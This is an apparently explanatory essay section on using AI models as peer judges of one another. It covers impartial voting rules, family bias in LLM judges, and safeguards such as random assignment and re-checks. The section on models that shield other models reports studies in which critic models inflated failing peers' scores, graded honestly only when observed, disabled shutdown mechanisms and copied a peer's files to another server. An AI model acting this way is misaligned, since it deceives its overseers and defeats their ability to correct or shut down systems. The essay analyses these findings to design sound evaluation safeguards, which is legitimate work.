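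The results give some support to peer judgement. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions with known answers, a model's accuracy correlated more strongly with the score its peers gave it (0.90) than with the score it gave itself (0.54). On the questions the models had written, peer scores correlated only moderately (0.52) with the ratings of a single human rater, one of the researchers.

The models also differed in how generously they rated. This can distort a ranking that excludes self-ratings, because a generous model raises every score but its own. With 12 models, a model whose ratings are one point higher than another's loses only 1/11 of a point relative to it. When Margalit and colleagues adjusted for these differences, no model moved more than two places.

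Partitioning the models into two groups of six that judge each other would make the ranking impartial, with a moderate drop in judges per model from eleven to six. The organisers would have to interleave the two groups' rankings in a fixed pattern, because if they compared marks across the groups, a model could rise by marking the other group down.

### Leaving out related models

A model may favour others from the same developer, so leaving out its opinion of itself may not be enough. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) proposes another form of interest exclusion, a majority vote among several models that omits any evaluator sharing lineage with the system under test. The 12 models in *Agents-as-Peers* would meet the majority condition, which requires seven. No developer supplied more than two of them, so for any pair of models, at least eight of the 12 come from other developers.

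Published evidence mostly measures the bias that this would remove, not how accurate the remaining jury would be. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four families of open-weight models judge one another's answers to 194 prompts. No model judged its own answers, and every judge saw each pair of answers in both orders. Let P(j, c) be the average support that a judge from family j gave to family c. They measured the bias for family f as

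P(f, f) − the average of P(j, f) over the other three families j.

This compares different judges' support for the same family's answers, so the quality of the answers cancels out. For example, the Yi judge gave the Yi models 49.7 per cent support and the other judges gave them an average of 42.1 per cent, a difference of 7.6 points. The differences for all four families were between 3.4 and 8.4 points. A simpler measure, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the rest, made the Yi judge look almost unbiased because the Yi models' answers were weak.

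Instead of omitting related judges, evaluators can balance them. *CoEval* (2026) uses judges from several families so that their preferences cancel, but figures from Awuni and colleagues suggest that they would cancel only partly. In a panel of four, a family's own judge raises its average support by a quarter of the measured bias. That is about 2.1 points for Gemma and 0.9 for Llama, so Gemma would still gain just over a point more than Llama. These were older models whose verdicts changed with the order of the answers more than half of the time, so the figures may not hold for current models.

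Omission is imperfect because a shared developer is only a rough sign of similarity. When Awuni and colleagues controlled for how predictable the answers were to each judge, the estimated family effect shrank by 61 per cent. They treat this result as descriptive, not as proof of a cause. But if judges do favour familiar text, they may also favour an unrelated model that learned to write in the same style, and a register of developers would not record that connection.

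Adding judges does not necessarily add information. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), accuracy rose only from 46.3 per cent with one copy of a small Qwen model to 47.5 per cent with three and 48.2 per cent with five, because the copies made the same mistakes. Mixing model families did not make the errors independent when all the judges used the same prompt. The majority condition counts evaluators, so an organiser could satisfy it with many judges that effectively cast one vote.

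Two other methods don't depend on leaving anyone out:

- **Subtracting the bias.** *Play Favorites* (2025) estimates how much a judge favours itself and its family, then removes that amount from its scores. This requires reference scores from an independent judge, so somebody still has to find one.
- **Peer prediction.** *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) recommends this for models that are stronger than any trusted judge, and reports that weaker models often work better as the experts in its method. It took 20 to 80 hours of computing on graphics processors to evaluate two small models on 37,000 questions.

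### Models that shield other models

Impartial rules assume that an agent cares only about its own fate, but AI models sometimes protect one another. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, by Yujin Potter and colleagues (2026), tested this with scenarios in which a "critic" model has to do a task that will lead to another model's shutdown. In one, the critic scores 20 of the other model's outputs, which are bad enough that honest scores would put that model below the threshold for removal.

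*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that all the models tested as evaluators protected the other model at least some of the time, though nobody told them to. Some raised the scores of failing peers, and some graded accurately only when they thought people were watching. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to take part, calling the other model's shutdown unethical. Models protected trusted collaborators most, but they also protected peers that had been uncooperative.

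*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, found an effect in the same direction in most scenarios but could not confirm its size. Gemini 3 Flash's rates differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points. When the replication replaced the other model with a human employee facing dismissal, the critics protected the human about as much, so the behaviour doesn't appear to be a special loyalty among AI systems.

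In a separate experiment with four models, Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* found that some models overrode the shutdown, some refused to cooperate with it and some complied fully. An organiser might therefore be able to select judges that comply, although a model that behaves well only when observed could pass the selection test.

An impartial rule would not correct this leniency. Suppose five models vote on whether to remove one of them, which is misaligned, and removal requires three of the other four votes. If each of the four independently reports the problem 90 per cent of the time, the vote succeeds in about 95 per cent of cases. If shielding lowers that rate to 50 per cent, the vote succeeds in only 31 per cent. An impartial rule could even make matters slightly worse by removing a selfish model's reason to mark its peers down, which might offset some of the leniency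 in an ordinary ranking.

Some critics also disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied the other model's files to another server, which no voting rule can prevent.

It is unclear how far these results apply outside the experiments. The company in the scenarios was fictional, and the researchers say the models may have been playing a role or repeating patterns from their training data. Kahn reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro also copied files frequently when the researchers ran a scenario in software that businesses use, but that situation was staged too. None of these experiments tested a vote under an impartial rule.

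### Voting rules and other safeguards

The problems with access, payment and secrecy call for safeguards that work before or after a vote. The reforms in Gujarat included several of these, and similar ones could apply to AI evaluation:

| Safeguard | Best case for relying on it | Best case against |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial rule or interest exclusion | The guarantee holds whatever the evaluators want, and anybody can check it from the published rule. | It needs several reports and does nothing about the evidence behind them. |
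| Random assignment | A developer cannot choose a lenient evaluator or replace a strict one. | It needs a pool of qualified evaluators, and the developer may still limit what they see. |
| Pooled payment | An evaluator's income does not depend on pleasing the developer. | METR took no fee from OpenAI and still worried about losing future access. |
| Re-checks | A second team can expose a false report whatever its cause. | Some judgements, such as whether progress is "dramatic", have no measurement to check against. |
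| Publication rights | The developer cannot bury an unfavourable verdict. | An evaluator may soften its own text, and cannot publish what it never saw. |

Field evidence supports combining random assignment, pooled payment and re-checks. In Gujarat, this combination made pollution auditors much more honest, although each auditor reported on a plant alone, so no voting rule was needed. Current AI evaluations resemble those audits more than they resemble a prize committee, since one or two organisations usually examine one developer. But the Gujarat auditors measured pollution at a chimney, whereas an AI evaluator may need the developer's help to see internal models and records at all. AI evaluators would therefore also need a right of access that does not depend on an invitation.

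Once several evaluators have that access, a voting rule becomes useful. A regulator could draw three evaluators at random from a register, show them the same evidence and let a model pass if at least two approve. The developer has no vote, and the random draw gives some protection against secret ties. If a developer secretly influences two evaluators on a register of ten, the chance that both are drawn, giving them enough votes to pass its model, is one in fifteen. If the register has only four names, the chance is one in two.
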